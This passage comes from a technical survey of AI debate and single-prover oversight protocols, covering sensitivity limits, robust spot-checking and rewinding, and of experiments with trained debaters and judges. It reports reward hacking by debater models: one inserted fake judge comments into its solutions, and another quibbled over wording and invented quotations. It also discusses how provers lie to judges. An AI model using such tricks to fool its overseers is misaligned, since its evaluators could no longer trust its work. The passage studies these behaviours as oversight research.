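The proof never uses anything Bob knows about the subject, so unlike in the earlier recursive protocols, Alice gains nothing by knowing more than he does.

The claim that RSA-2048 has no factor in any of 100 intervals is true only if all 100 subclaims are true, so its sensitivity is 100, and Bob can reject it without knowing that the number is composite. Alice can stay within a sensitivity limit of 4 by splitting each interval into four, but after five rounds she has only 1,024 intervals, each far too large for the judge to check. If the rules allowed enough rounds to reach single numbers, Bob's chance of catching her would be negligible.

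A short program with a source of random numbers could play Bob. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) makes the more general point that one can turn a debate with an efficient honest opponent into a single-prover protocol with the same guarantees. A skilled Bob could still be useful, because he can pick a paper he suspects and expose Alice sooner than random sampling would.

### What an honest Alice needs

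An honest Alice wins every debate if she has an argument whose subclaims she can produce and answer correctly at every step, and whose sensitivity stays at or below ρ throughout. With 99 subclaims at each of five levels, she answers 495 subclaims in each debate and never has to build the rest of the tree.

The honest debater also has to be very reliable. Suppose she lost one debate in 1,000 because of mistakes. Over 4,100 debates she would lose at least once about 98% of the time, and the judge could hardly tell her from a liar who loses one in 880.

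The combining rule must also be right. If Alice could choose the 99 papers herself, she might leave out the unfavourable ones. Her conclusion could then be false even though all her subclaims were true, and Bob would find nothing wrong. Li and colleagues assume that people can easily tell when correct answers to the subclaims would settle the claim. The rule may reject a decomposition that is hard to verify, in which case Alice loses. For a literature review, someone must therefore confirm that the list of papers is complete, or at least fair.

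### The same condition as stability

Both protocols accept the same arguments, because an argument is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity (fbs) at the true answers is at most ρ. In the 2025 protocol, Bob gives a probability for every combination of answers. Let w_B be the probability he gives to the combination where exactly the answers in B are wrong. If each answer may be wrong with probability at most ε, the weights of the sets containing it add up to at most ε. Finding the highest probability Bob can give to a wrong conclusion is therefore the same linear program that defines fbs, with a limit of ε instead of 1. That probability is ε × fbs, capped at 1.

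Brown-Cohen and colleagues added this proof when they revised their paper in July 2026. The first version had an error in its main theorem because its definition of stability used probabilities conditional on earlier answers. Chen, Li and Xun found the error, helped fix it and became co-authors. They then wrote the new protocol with Brown-Cohen.

In the new protocol, Bob can check the condition himself because he measures sensitivity at Alice's answers, which he can see. A related condition, which Chen and colleagues call robustness, amounts to giving every answer the same weight.

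### A guarantee for every question

The new theorem holds for every question, while the 2025 theorem held only on average. Bob's strategy also works against every Alice, so he no longer has to adapt it to the Alice he faces.

Li and colleagues therefore describe honesty as a dominant strategy for both debaters. An honest Alice with a suitable argument wins every time, so no other strategy can do better. Bob almost certainly wins by sampling at random if the debate is repeated often enough, so he has almost nothing to gain from another strategy. The researchers did not train any models to test this.

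Honesty is Alice's dominant strategy only when she has an argument within the limit. Suppose 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption. The conclusion is true, but with ρ = 4 an honest Alice loses immediately. If she instead claims that 66 do, she is lying about 16 of them. Bob picks one of those 16 24% of the time, and if there are four similar levels below, he may expose her only about once in 940 debates. Training that scored each debate separately would therefore teach her to give a false argument for the right answer when the evidence is close. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it only covers wrong answers to the main question.

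### Why no protocol can do much better

Li and colleagues also proved that checking such an argument takes a number of questions proportional to ρ^d, as long as asking is the only way to learn about human judgement. They treat Bob and the judge as a single checker, show the checker the whole tree, and let it exchange any messages with Alice. Suppose the checker asks at most m questions and every step in the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ. The proof compares two situations:

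1. Start with a situation where the claim is true, and work out how likely the checker is to ask about each leaf. These probabilities add up to at most m.
2. Sensitivities multiply from level to level, so the tree as a whole has a sensitivity of at least ρ^d. Some sensitive set of leaves must therefore attract very little attention, with probabilities that add up to at most m/ρ^d.
3. Reverse the human answers on that set. The claim is now false, but if Alice sends the same messages as before, the checker notices a difference only when it asks about one of those leaves.

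The checker therefore gives different verdicts in the two situations with probability at most m/ρ^d. To be right at least 95% of the time in both, it must ask at least 0.9 × ρ^d questions, or about 790 in the five-level example. Repeated sampling needs about 2,600 for the same reliability, roughly three times as many. Li and colleagues credit the theory of how sensitivities multiply to *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures* (Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan, 2013).

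The number m includes Bob's questions to the oracle, which stand for his own predictions of what people would say. So the single-step check doesn't contradict the theorem, even though the judge asks only one question in it. Bob may have to make billions of predictions to know which step to point to.

The theorem assumes that the leaf questions are all different. If 99 subclaims came down to the same question, one answer would settle them all. The theorem also concerns one particular tree, so Alice may be able to find a less sensitive argument for the same claim using other evidence.

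### Which arguments the limit excludes

If every step of an argument must hold, its sensitivity equals the number of steps. Grouping the steps doesn't lower it. When Alice splits a transcript into halves, each split has a sensitivity of only 2, but a million steps need 20 levels, and the sensitivities multiply to 2^20, which is again about a million. With ρ = 4 and five levels, the protocol would accept a chain of up to 1,024 steps, but the judge could check every step with fewer questions than the repeated debates would need.

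Barnes anticipated this trade-off in 2025. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, she wrote that an honest argument has to be both stable and compact, and that what matters is how quickly exploring it produces evidence about who is lying. The quantity ρ^d measures this.

There is a good case for the limit when arguments are built from human judgements. Li and colleagues argue that people should distrust an argument that relies on fuzzy judgements at every step and fails if one of them is wrong. The case is weaker for mathematics, where each step can be practically certain and a long proof can be sound.

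Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that the important questions divide into two kinds: those whose answers depend on every step being exactly right, such as mathematical proofs, and those that rest on plenty of noisy evidence, such as much of science. They suggest leaving mathematical subclaims to Lean. Software doesn't fit neatly into either kind. One wrong line can break a program, so a line-by-line argument that the code is correct depends on every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that Alice support her code with many tests, so that her case doesn't depend on any one of them. But this only works if passing most of the tests shows that the code is good enough, which may not be true if an attacker needs only one flaw.

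Alice could in principle add redundancy to any argument by rewriting it as algebra over a finite field, much as the proof of IP = PSPACE does. In a reply on the 2025 post, Irving said that this is why Alice must be able to answer every subclaim herself. Without that requirement, she could always make an argument stable by adding enough evidence from subclaims she can't answer.

### Ways past the limit

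The revised 2025 paper left open whether stability was necessary. The lower bound shows that it is, for protocols that split claims in this way and treat human judgement as a black box. Li and colleagues see two possible ways forward. One is to use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, perhaps by exploiting the limits on what she can compute. Their protocol does not use his abilities at all.

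The other option is to assume something about how people judge. Chen and colleagues have a protocol that needs only one question when the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, but nobody has shown that human judgement has that kind of structure. Li and colleagues doubt that the methods behind IP = PSPACE could be adapted to people, but leave open whether some weaker assumption would be enough.

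## One prover instead of two: spot-checking robust computations

In sensitivity-limited debate, Bob only measures how sensitive Alice's argument is and picks subclaims at random. A judge with a computer could do both without him. In a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Chen and colleagues aim to remove the opponent. They object that debate protects the judge only if the two models have equal abilities, both have the right incentives, and one of them argues for the truth.

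Their protocols have a single prover, Alice, who may lie in any way. The judge has a program that asks an oracle, such as a person or a database, some questions, and wants to know the program's output without asking all of them.

### Programs that no single prover can vouch for

No such protocol works for every program. With only one prover, for example, a judge can't efficiently check whether a person would say yes to an odd number of a billion questions. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved a general result of this kind in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*. Their oracle gives a random answer to each new question and the same answer if asked again. For any running time t, there are programs with about t steps whose output no judge can verify with a number of questions that grows more slowly than t.

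Many cryptographic proofs are secure only because a cheat has limited computing power. Barbara and colleagues show that such limits don't help here, because cheating takes almost no extra work. Suppose the oracle answers no to question 812, but a yes would have made Alice's claim true. She runs the honest prover's program and gives it the oracle's real answers, except that she changes the answer to question 812 to yes. Her messages are then exactly what an honest prover would have sent if the oracle had answered yes. The judge can detect this only by asking the oracle question 812.

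A second theorem sets a minimum length for Alice's messages when the claim is that a witness exists. Suppose each possible witness has 200 bits and its own set of oracle questions that confirm it. If Alice may send only 50 bits, she has 2^50 possible messages. A judge who asks up to 1,000 questions after each message could ask at most about 2^60 different questions across all possible messages, far too few to cover 2^200 possible witnesses.

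### Programs that tolerate wrong answers

These impossibility proofs use programs whose output can depend on a single answer. Chen and colleagues therefore consider only robust programs. A program is ε-robust if changing up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes its output. They argue that this condition is natural when the oracle stands for human judgement, because people make mistakes and an output that a few mistakes can change doesn't mean much.

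The definition has to allow for questions that depend on earlier answers. Suppose a review asks whether a study is randomised and, if so, how well the researchers ran it. If Alice lies about the first question, the program asks different later questions. Each later answer counts as wrong only if it is false for the question the program actually asks. A single lie therefore counts as one error, even if it changes every later question.

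Now suppose the program asks ℓ questions, and Alice writes down a list of answers that leads to a false output. More than εℓ of her answers must be wrong, because with fewer errors a robust program would still have given the right output. If the judge picks an entry at random and puts its question to the oracle, the chance of missing the lie is less than 1 − ε. The chance that k independent checks all miss is at most

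(1 − ε)^k

For ε = 0.1, about 263 checks bring this down to 2^(−40), or roughly one in a trillion. For ε = 0.01, it takes about 2,760. The length of the list doesn't appear in the formula, so 263 checks are enough whether the list has ten thousand answers or ten billion.

Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This guards against scattered human errors, but it doesn't necessarily raise ε. Suppose a conclusion holds only if the answer to each of 100 questions is yes, so one wrong answer in 100 can overturn it. If nine people answer each question, five wrong answers to the same question are enough, and 5 in 900 is a smaller fraction than 1 in 100. Because Alice can concentrate her lies on one question, overturning the conclusion has to require wrong answers to many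 questions. Chen and colleagues leave open how to turn redundancy into a theory.

They also require a program to be robust on every input of a given length. A majority vote among 99 papers would fail this requirement if any input could produce a vote of 50 to 49. Guan and colleagues need robustness only on the input in question, so their later protocol can handle a vote of 66 to 33 even if other inputs would produce close votes.

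### Equal weights and better weights

If 66 of the 99 papers support a claim, 17 wrong answers can overturn it. A judge who checks one paper at random therefore has at least a 17 in 99 chance, or 17%, of catching a lying Alice. In sensitivity-limited debate, Bob considers only the 66 papers that Alice says support her, because lying about the other 33 wouldn't help her. This raises the chance of catching her to 17 in 66, or 26%.

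Li and colleagues show that if a program is ε-robust, its fractional block sensitivity is at most about 1/ε. The bound follows from giving each of the ℓ answers a weight of 1/(εℓ). Any set of errors that changes the output has more than εℓ members, so its weights add up to more than 1. This satisfies the rule for Bob's weights, and the total weight is 1/ε.

Bob's advantage grows with depth. In an argument with five levels of this kind, as few as one leaf in 6,700 may be false when the main claim is false, but Bob's weighted choices lead to a false leaf about once in 880 debates. An honest Alice also has less to do in a debate, where she answers 495 subclaims, than in the spot check, where she has to work out all 9.5 billion leaves.

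Neither approach covers everything the other does. Chen and colleagues can check any robust program, but the whole program must be fixed at the start. Li and colleagues let Alice produce her argument as the debate goes on, but every step must use an agreed combining rule.

### Fixing the list before sampling it

The calculation above assumes a written list of answers, which may be too long for the judge to receive. If Alice supplies only the entries the judge asks for, she can make each one truthful even though no truthful list leads to the output she claims. The judge has to know that the entries come from one fixed list, that this list produces the claimed output, and that each entry contains the question the program would have asked.

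Chen and colleagues use an interactive proof of proximity, in which the judge reads only a few entries of a long list and almost certainly rejects it if it is far from every list with a required property. Here the property is that the program outputs yes when it uses the answers in the list. If Alice's claim is false, the true list of questions and answers is far from every list with this property, because the program is robust. A judge who could read a few entries of the true list would therefore reject her claim.

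The judge has no direct access to the true list, so Alice supplies the entries at the end of the exchange. The judge checks her answers by asking the oracle. If none of the program's questions depend on earlier answers, working out the questions doesn't involve the oracle, so Alice can use an existing single-prover protocol to show that she did it correctly. If both the questions and the answers are right, the entries must match the true list, and the judge rejects the false claim.

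### When later questions depend on earlier answers

Suppose the program's first-level questions are whether each of 400 studies is randomised, and its second-level questions are about flaws in the ones that are. To check a second-level question, the judge has to confirm, without reading all the first-level answers, that the question follows from them. The obvious way to do this is to run a second proof of proximity on the list of first-level answers.

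That isn't enough, because it shows only that the question follows from some list close to the true one. There may be many such lists, and they may lead to different second-level questions, since the part of the program that chooses those questions might not be robust even though the whole program is. Alice could see which entries the judge wants and then use whichever nearby list suits her.

To prevent this, Chen and colleagues make Alice send a checksum of each level's list at the start. A checksum is a short string calculated from a longer one, like the last digit of a book's ISBN, which reveals a mistyped digit. They design theirs so that two different lists never have the same checksum if both are close to the same third list. Alice might find a very different list with the right checksum, but the proof of proximity rules that out. That leaves at most one list she can use, so she can't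 switch to another later.

The judge then works backwards. The first proof covers the program's output, the next covers the sampled questions at the last level, and so on. The first-level questions depend only on the program's input, so an ordinary single-prover protocol can check them.

This protocol is secure even if Alice has unlimited computing power, but the judge has a lot to do besides asking questions. Part of that work grows with εℓ, the number of errors the program can tolerate. With a million answers and ε = 0.1, εℓ is 100,000. A program that tolerates 10% errors also tolerates 0.1%, so the judge could set ε to 0.001. That would reduce εℓ to 1,000 but require about 100 times as many questions. If people answer the questions and a computer does the rest, the judge would probably prefer the larger ε.

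### Shorter protocols that use cryptography

If Alice has limited computing power, the judge can rely on a hash, the short fingerprint that cloud servers use to commit to their memory. Alice writes out her whole list and sends its hash. She then uses Joe Kilian's 1992 protocol to prove that she knows a list that matches the hash and leads to the claimed output. The judge picks 2/ε positions at random. Alice reveals those entries with evidence that they match the hash, and the judge puts the questions to the oracle.

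For ε = 0.1, the judge asks 20 questions and misses a false answer at most 12% of the time. Repeating the protocol lowers this rate further. The number of levels no longer affects the number of questions, because the hash fixes the whole list at once. But the protocol fails if Alice can find two lists with the same hash.

Chen and colleagues have another protocol that needs only one question to the oracle and doesn't require robustness. It works if the oracle O is a low-degree polynomial over a finite field. Alice constructs a polynomial G whose value at i is the program's ith question, and a polynomial F whose value at i is the oracle's answer. If she is honest, F(z) = O(G(z)) at every point z in the field, including points that don't correspond to any question.

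Alice commits to both polynomials and proves that the program outputs yes with these questions and answers. The judge then picks a random z, asks Alice for F(z) and G(z), and asks the oracle for O(G(z)). If she has changed even one answer, F and O(G) are different polynomials and agree at very few points. If their degree is at most 100 million and the field has 2^128 elements, the chance that the judge picks one of those points is at most about 3 in 10^31.

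This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem. Barbara and colleagues change one answer and leave the others alone, which can't be done when the answers are values of a low-degree polynomial, because two different low-degree polynomials differ almost everywhere.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the oracle could represent a database such as the web, since one can extend any database to a low-degree polynomial. Someone the judge trusts would have to calculate the polynomial's value at a random point, which may mean going through the whole database. Like Shamir's protocol, this one doesn't work when the oracle is a person.

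### Rewinding the model

In October 2026, Guan and colleagues found a way to fix Alice's answers without checksums or cryptography. The judge saves a snapshot of the model's state and restores it before each question. As with separate copies, no answer can then depend on the other questions. The protocol goes as follows:

1. Alice runs the program and records the result of every step, including the oracle's answers. She encodes the record but doesn't send it.
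2. The judge reads a few positions of the encoding, restoring Alice's state before each one, and checks that it is close to the encoding of a valid record with the claimed output. This takes several rounds, and the judge reads Alice's later messages in the same way.
3. The judge picks some of the program's oracle questions at random, recovers them and their recorded answers with Alice's help, and asks the oracle.

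The encoding is an error-correcting code, so the encodings of any two different records differ in many places. A string close to a valid encoding therefore corresponds to only one record, and the judge can recover parts of that record without reading the rest.

The theorem covers a circuit with S gates, n input bits and m output bits that is ε-robust on the given input. An honest Alice always convinces the judge, while a dishonest one, even with unlimited computing power, convinces the judge of a false output with probability at most 1/3. Running the protocol 26 times independently reduces this probability to below 2^(−40). The judge must process the circuit once in advance but can then check it on many inputs. An honest Alice's running time is proportional to the size of the computation, plus a small amount of extra time for the spot checks.

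The table compares this protocol with the four from Chen and colleagues. It leaves out constant and logarithmic factors and the overhead of repetition. D is the depth of the circuit, and d is the number of levels of questions.

| Protocol | What it requires | Questions to the oracle | Judge's computing time | Which provers it is secure against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions fixed in advance | ε-robust program | 1/ε | εℓD + 1/ε + n | Any |
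| Questions in d levels | ε-robust program | d/ε | d × (εℓD + 1/ε + n) | Any |
| Hashing | ε-robust program | 1/ε | 1/ε + n | Those with polynomial time |
| Polynomial oracle | Low-degree oracle | 1 | n | Those with polynomial time |
| Rewinding | ε-robust program on this input | 1/ε | n + m + 1/ε, after preparation | Any that the judge can rewind |

Rewinding is possible only if the judge controls the machine that runs the model. Each snapshot must include the model's source of random numbers, and the model must not be able to store information outside it. The theorem also doesn't count the work of saving and restoring, but a real model's state has to be copied each time.

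### Checking up to 67 million answers

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol with a version of the 2018 MNIST judge, the network that predicts a digit from six pixels. Their oracle takes six pixels of an image and a candidate digit, and returns yes if the network would predict that digit and no otherwise. The program queries the oracle on many random sets of pixels from the same image and returns whether most answers are yes.

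The experiments used 50 images and programs with between 2^8 and 2^26 oracle questions. The median ε stayed between 0.30 and 0.32, so the judge needed only about 76 questions to keep the chance of accepting a false output below 2^(−40). The table shows median results for some of the program sizes.

| Oracle questions in the program | Questions the judge asks | Time to run the program directly | Judge's time |
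|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 0.00006 ms | 0.45 ms |
| 65,536 | 76 | 0.015 ms | 0.69 ms |
| About 1 million | 76 | 0.24 ms | 0.95 ms |
| About 4 million | 76 | 0.95 ms | 1.1 ms |
| About 17 million | 78 | 3.8 ms | 1.5 ms |
| About 67 million | 80 | 15.5 ms | 1.9 ms |

Checking became faster than running the program once the program asked about seven million questions. At the largest size, the judge took an eighth as long as running the program and asked one question for every 840,000 the program asked. Guan and colleagues had calculated the oracle's answers beforehand, so each question took less than a billionth of a second to answer. If each answer required a large model or a person, checking would become faster than running the program at much smaller sizes. Alice took about 60 times as long as running the program directly, or 0.9 seconds at the largest size.

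The experiment gives little evidence about whether real tasks are robust, because Guan and colleagues chose images with an ε of at least 1/8 in the smallest program. They note that the judge could have estimated the majority without a prover by sampling about 76 sets of pixels. The protocol is needed when a program does something more complicated with the answers or uses them to choose later questions, and the test programs did neither.

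They chose how many questions the judge should ask by calculating ε exactly for each program, which requires counting all the votes. A judge who had counted them would already know the output. In practice, someone would have to justify a value of ε in advance, and if it were too high, the judge might ask too few questions. In sensitivity-limited debate, Bob avoids this problem by measuring sensitivity at the answers Alice gives.

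In these tests, an ordinary program played an honest Alice. The tests did not involve rewinding a language model, and the evidence that the protocol catches cheating comes from the mathematical proof.

### Rewinding compared with a cryptographic proof

Blockchains already use succinct non-interactive arguments (SNARGs), which are short cryptographic proofs that a computation is correct. The prover sends one message, which anyone can check quickly. But proving the result of a general program can take ten thousand to a million times as much computation as running it, according to an estimate by Justin Thaler cited by Ron Rothblum, who worked on the rewinding protocol.

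Specialised systems do much better. *Flock* (Bünz, Rothblum and Wang, 2026) describes a system that proves many evaluations of a hash function at once. For SHA-256, a widely used hash function, it is more than nine times as fast as the previous best system.

Guan and colleagues replaced the cryptographic commitments in Flock's proof method with rewinding. Their prover was 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast as Flock's. On the largest test, of about a million hash evaluations, proving time fell from 19.8 seconds to 10.6.

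Part of the gain comes from not having to hash the proof. The prover also saves time by finishing only the parts of the encoding that the judge asks to see. The rewinding version can also use a lower security level. Guan and colleagues considered 40 bits enough because a prover that the judge can rewind gets only one attempt, which the judge observes. Flock is designed for 128 bits because someone trying to forge a SNARG can make unlimited attempts in private.

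These computations didn't query an oracle. Standard SNARGs can't handle oracle queries, even in robust programs, so the test measures only the savings from rewinding.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

SNARGs also depend on unproved assumptions, such as that nobody can find two inputs with the same hash. Guan and colleagues argue that AI has made such assumptions riskier to rely on. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. Lance Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that OpenAI's refutation came with a computer-checked proof in Lean and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Other researchers used the refutation to give a subexponential algorithm for the discrete logarithm problem on elliptic curves, which underlies much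 of the encryption on the internet.

Neither result automatically breaks the hash functions that Flock relies on, because an algorithm that is faster for very large problems may be no faster at the sizes people use. But if a hash function did fail, a forged proof would pass every check and the judge would not know. The risk is greater when the prover is an advanced AI model, since it might find an attack before anyone else does.

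Rewinding avoids this risk because its guarantee also covers provers with unlimited computing power. The judge must instead trust that restoring a snapshot removes everything the model has learned since it was taken. The people who run the machine can at least inspect its memory and storage, but nobody can check every possible algorithm.

### Arguments that still need an opponent

Debate can handle computations that aren't robust. Suppose a conclusion is true only if a person would say yes to all of 1,000 questions, and Alice lies about one. A judge who asks 500 of the questions at random has only a 50% chance of finding the lie. By the impossibility theorem, no single-prover protocol can fix this in general. In the single-step check, Bob points to the false answer and the judge asks only that question.

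An honest and capable opponent can therefore reduce the judge's questions from hundreds or thousands to one. The single-prover protocols work without such an opponent, but the judge must know that the program is robust.

They also require the judge to have the program. Chen and colleagues leave open how to check a model's work on a task that nobody knows how to write as a program. In the debate about caffeine, Alice could supply the research plan herself, as long as people could judge each step and its justification. Chen and colleagues also call for experiments to find out which realistic oversight tasks are robust.

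## Experiments with trained models

Most experiments with real debaters use a game that is simpler than the protocols above and lets the judge read the whole exchange. They test one part of the idea: whether a judge decides better after seeing pieces that opposing debaters have chosen from a long text or argument. Irving and colleagues tried this with pixels in 2018, and later researchers used passages from stories.

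### Debates about a story the judge can't read

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debate on hard questions about science-fiction stories from QuALITY, the reading test that Guan and Hou later used. Two people who had read the story defended different answers, one right and one wrong, before a judge who hadn't read it. Each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations, which the website marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and lost a few points for every extra round. Twelve of the 19 participants belonged to New York University's debating team.

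For comparison, judges also questioned a single expert who defended the wrong answer half the time, a set-up known as consultancy. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The researchers estimated the highest achievable score at about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had faulty answers.

When GPT-4 played the experts, there was no clear difference between debate and consultancy. Human judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already used, and it was bad at deceiving judges. They chose correctly in 87% of the consultancies where GPT-4 defended the wrong answer, compared with 60% where a human did.

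Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their debaters, based on GPT-4-Turbo, drafted 16 arguments at a time and used the one a second model rated most persuasive. Judges read at most 900 words, with genuine quotations marked. The table shows how often the judges were right.

| Judge | Question and answers only | Consultancy | Debate |
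|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%. Making the debaters more persuasive raised the model judge's accuracy because it helped the side with the right answer more, while making consultants more persuasive lowered it. This supports the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least when both sides can quote a text that contains the truth. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) then trained debaters against themselves and found that judges' accuracy rose by 4 percentage points (*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*).

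### How a quotation resembles a sub-proof

In the human debates, the judge saw 3.5% of the story on average, or about 970 of 27,700 characters. Debaters chose the passages they expected to help them win, and the judge could rely on the wording, much as the judge in the ledger game can look up an entry. If Alice quotes a line out of context, Bob can quote the next one.

In the ledger game, a false total always leads to a false entry, but a story may contain no single passage that settles the question, since the answer can depend on hints scattered throughout. The debaters also don't split a disputed passage into smaller claims. Michael and colleagues excluded questions that one or two sentences could settle, so their judges had to weigh evidence and could be wrong even if they understood every quotation.

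The judge also depends on Bob to find the right passage. In 46% of the human debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 25%, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other.

Khan and colleagues point out that the 2018 proposal is stricter than their experiment, because the proposal's judge can settle the whole debate by ruling on one small part. They also limit their findings to debates with verified evidence. Without it, a liar could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is right.

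### When the judge can see the whole problem

Debaters who can read a story hidden from the judge have an advantage that doesn't come from reasoning. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate helps less when the judge can also read the passage. Kenton, Siegel and others (2024) also found smaller gains in mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge had the same information as the debaters but less skill.

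Elasky and colleagues tested debate on 976 programming problems and on 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where a solver must work out a rule and produce an exact grid. A strong model proposed an answer. A critic, based on the same model, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model saw the problem, the answer and the arguments, and judged whether the answer was correct. In the consultancy version, the proposer defended its own answer without a critic. Hidden tests or target grids established whether each answer was actually correct.

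The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right answers and wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. The last two columns of the table show how often judges that reached the right verdict had checked the answer themselves.

| Proposer and critic / judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy, in points | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
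|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The last two differences could be due to chance. In those pairings, the critic was no better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it. In the other three, the critic was better than the unaided judge, and the judge did check the critic's opinion. Debate reduced these judges' approval rate for wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points.

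A useful critic often gave the judge something specific to test, such as an input on which the program would fail. This comes close to the single-step check, because a judge that can't solve the problem may still be able to trace one input through the program. But the critic was free to agree with the proposer, so the two weren't always opponents.

Later rebuttals added no measurable gain. The gain also depended on the judge and its prompt. For the first pairing, it fell from 14.0 points to 7.3 with a simpler prompt for the judge. It fell to 3.3 with the original prompt and Qwen3.5-122B as the judge, mainly because the stronger judge did better without a critic. Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation as a hypothesis, since five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

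A 2025 study by Engels, Baek and others examined how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows between the overseer and the system it oversees. It compared debate with the party game Mafia, a contest over hidden flaws in code, and a war game. When models oversaw stronger models in a chain, debate had the highest success rate for a fixed gap in skill. Success rates fell in all four games as the overseen system grew stronger.

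### People and models as judges

If models are to stand in for human judges during training, debate needs to help them too. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of judge in experiments with 507 people and several models. The debates covered ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. Each judge chose a statement before and after the debate.

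With debate, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy didn't improve accuracy (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Guessing would score 50%, so debate helped mainly by correcting false beliefs that many people started with. In a separate experiment, people then answered questions about a related subtopic, and their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The researchers treat this as evidence that the benefit carries over, but the change wasn't statistically significant. Weighted votes among several people gave the best result, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

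Model judges had less room to improve. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be due to chance. Adding more model judges didn't produce a significant gain. When the judges on a panel were all the same model and discussed the case, those in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, while on panels of different models they gave up wrong answers more often.

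### Training against a weaker judge

Training puts more pressure on a judge, because it reinforces any trick that wins. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play both roles in debates about competition-style mathematics. As Alice, it wrote a solution, and as Bob, it wrote a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward was her share of the votes, and Bob's was the remaining share. The judge stayed the same throughout training, which didn't use the correct answers.

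| What determined Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| A judge who saw only her solution | 72.6% |
| A judge who also saw Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

The larger difference came later in training. Without Bob, Alice learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge. About 90% of her solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and Alice's accuracy fell while her reward kept rising. This is reward hacking, in which a model exploits errors in whatever scores it. With Bob, her accuracy stayed near its peak, which matters because on real tasks nobody has the correct answers that would show when to stop training.

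Bob helped only because his critiques had a word limit. In early runs without one, they grew longer and he won almost every time. Even with the limit and an instruction to be honest, he learned to quibble over the wording of problems. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning, he also invented quotations. Letting Alice reply restored much of the accuracy she lost with the weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues mention another team's training runs on easier problems, in which Alice's accuracy improved even as the critic learned to fool the judge.

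The scoring rule also made Bob's task harder than in the single-step check, where one wrong step is enough for him to win. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, a flawed solution could still end in the right number, so a judge who saw the flaw might still have to solve the problem to know whom to favour.

Full training runs are expensive, so the research group Arcadia Alignment tried a cheaper substitute in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026). For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each. The researchers favoured the texts that did best with a weaker judge, as training would. With 20 rebuttals to each critique, this cost about $500 per problem.

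Choosing the solutions the judge ranked highest lowered accuracy on coding problems, and adding a critic removed that effect. Favouring the most effective critiques over ordinary ones made no measurable difference, though 28 problems may be too few to detect a small one. Rebuttals helped with code and puzzles but hurt with Lean proofs.

Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, consider it essential to train the critic, Bob, alongside Alice, because a fixed critic did no better than no critic in their preliminary training runs. One possible reason for the difference is that training lets Alice learn tricks that work on many problems, which choosing among solutions to a single problem can't reproduce.

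### Splitting claims with trained models

These debaters didn't have to split claims into subclaims whose answers settle the original question. The guarantees that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved for prover-estimator debate depend on such a split, and on an honest Alice who can answer the subclaims with very few exceptions. The models that Elasky and colleagues tested could tell right from wrong 76% to 91% of the time when judging whole answers, but nobody has measured how reliable they would be on a long tree of subclaims.

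Guan and Hou trained models to split claims in their test of prover-estimator debate. They tried models with 1 billion, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, and neither of the larger two learned to play well. With the smallest model, Bob's accuracy stayed around 60% and Alice's behaviour barely changed during training. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, Alice's subclaims had little to do with the claims above them, and Bob gave each one a probability near 50%. The largest model took four days to complete 120 rounds of training.

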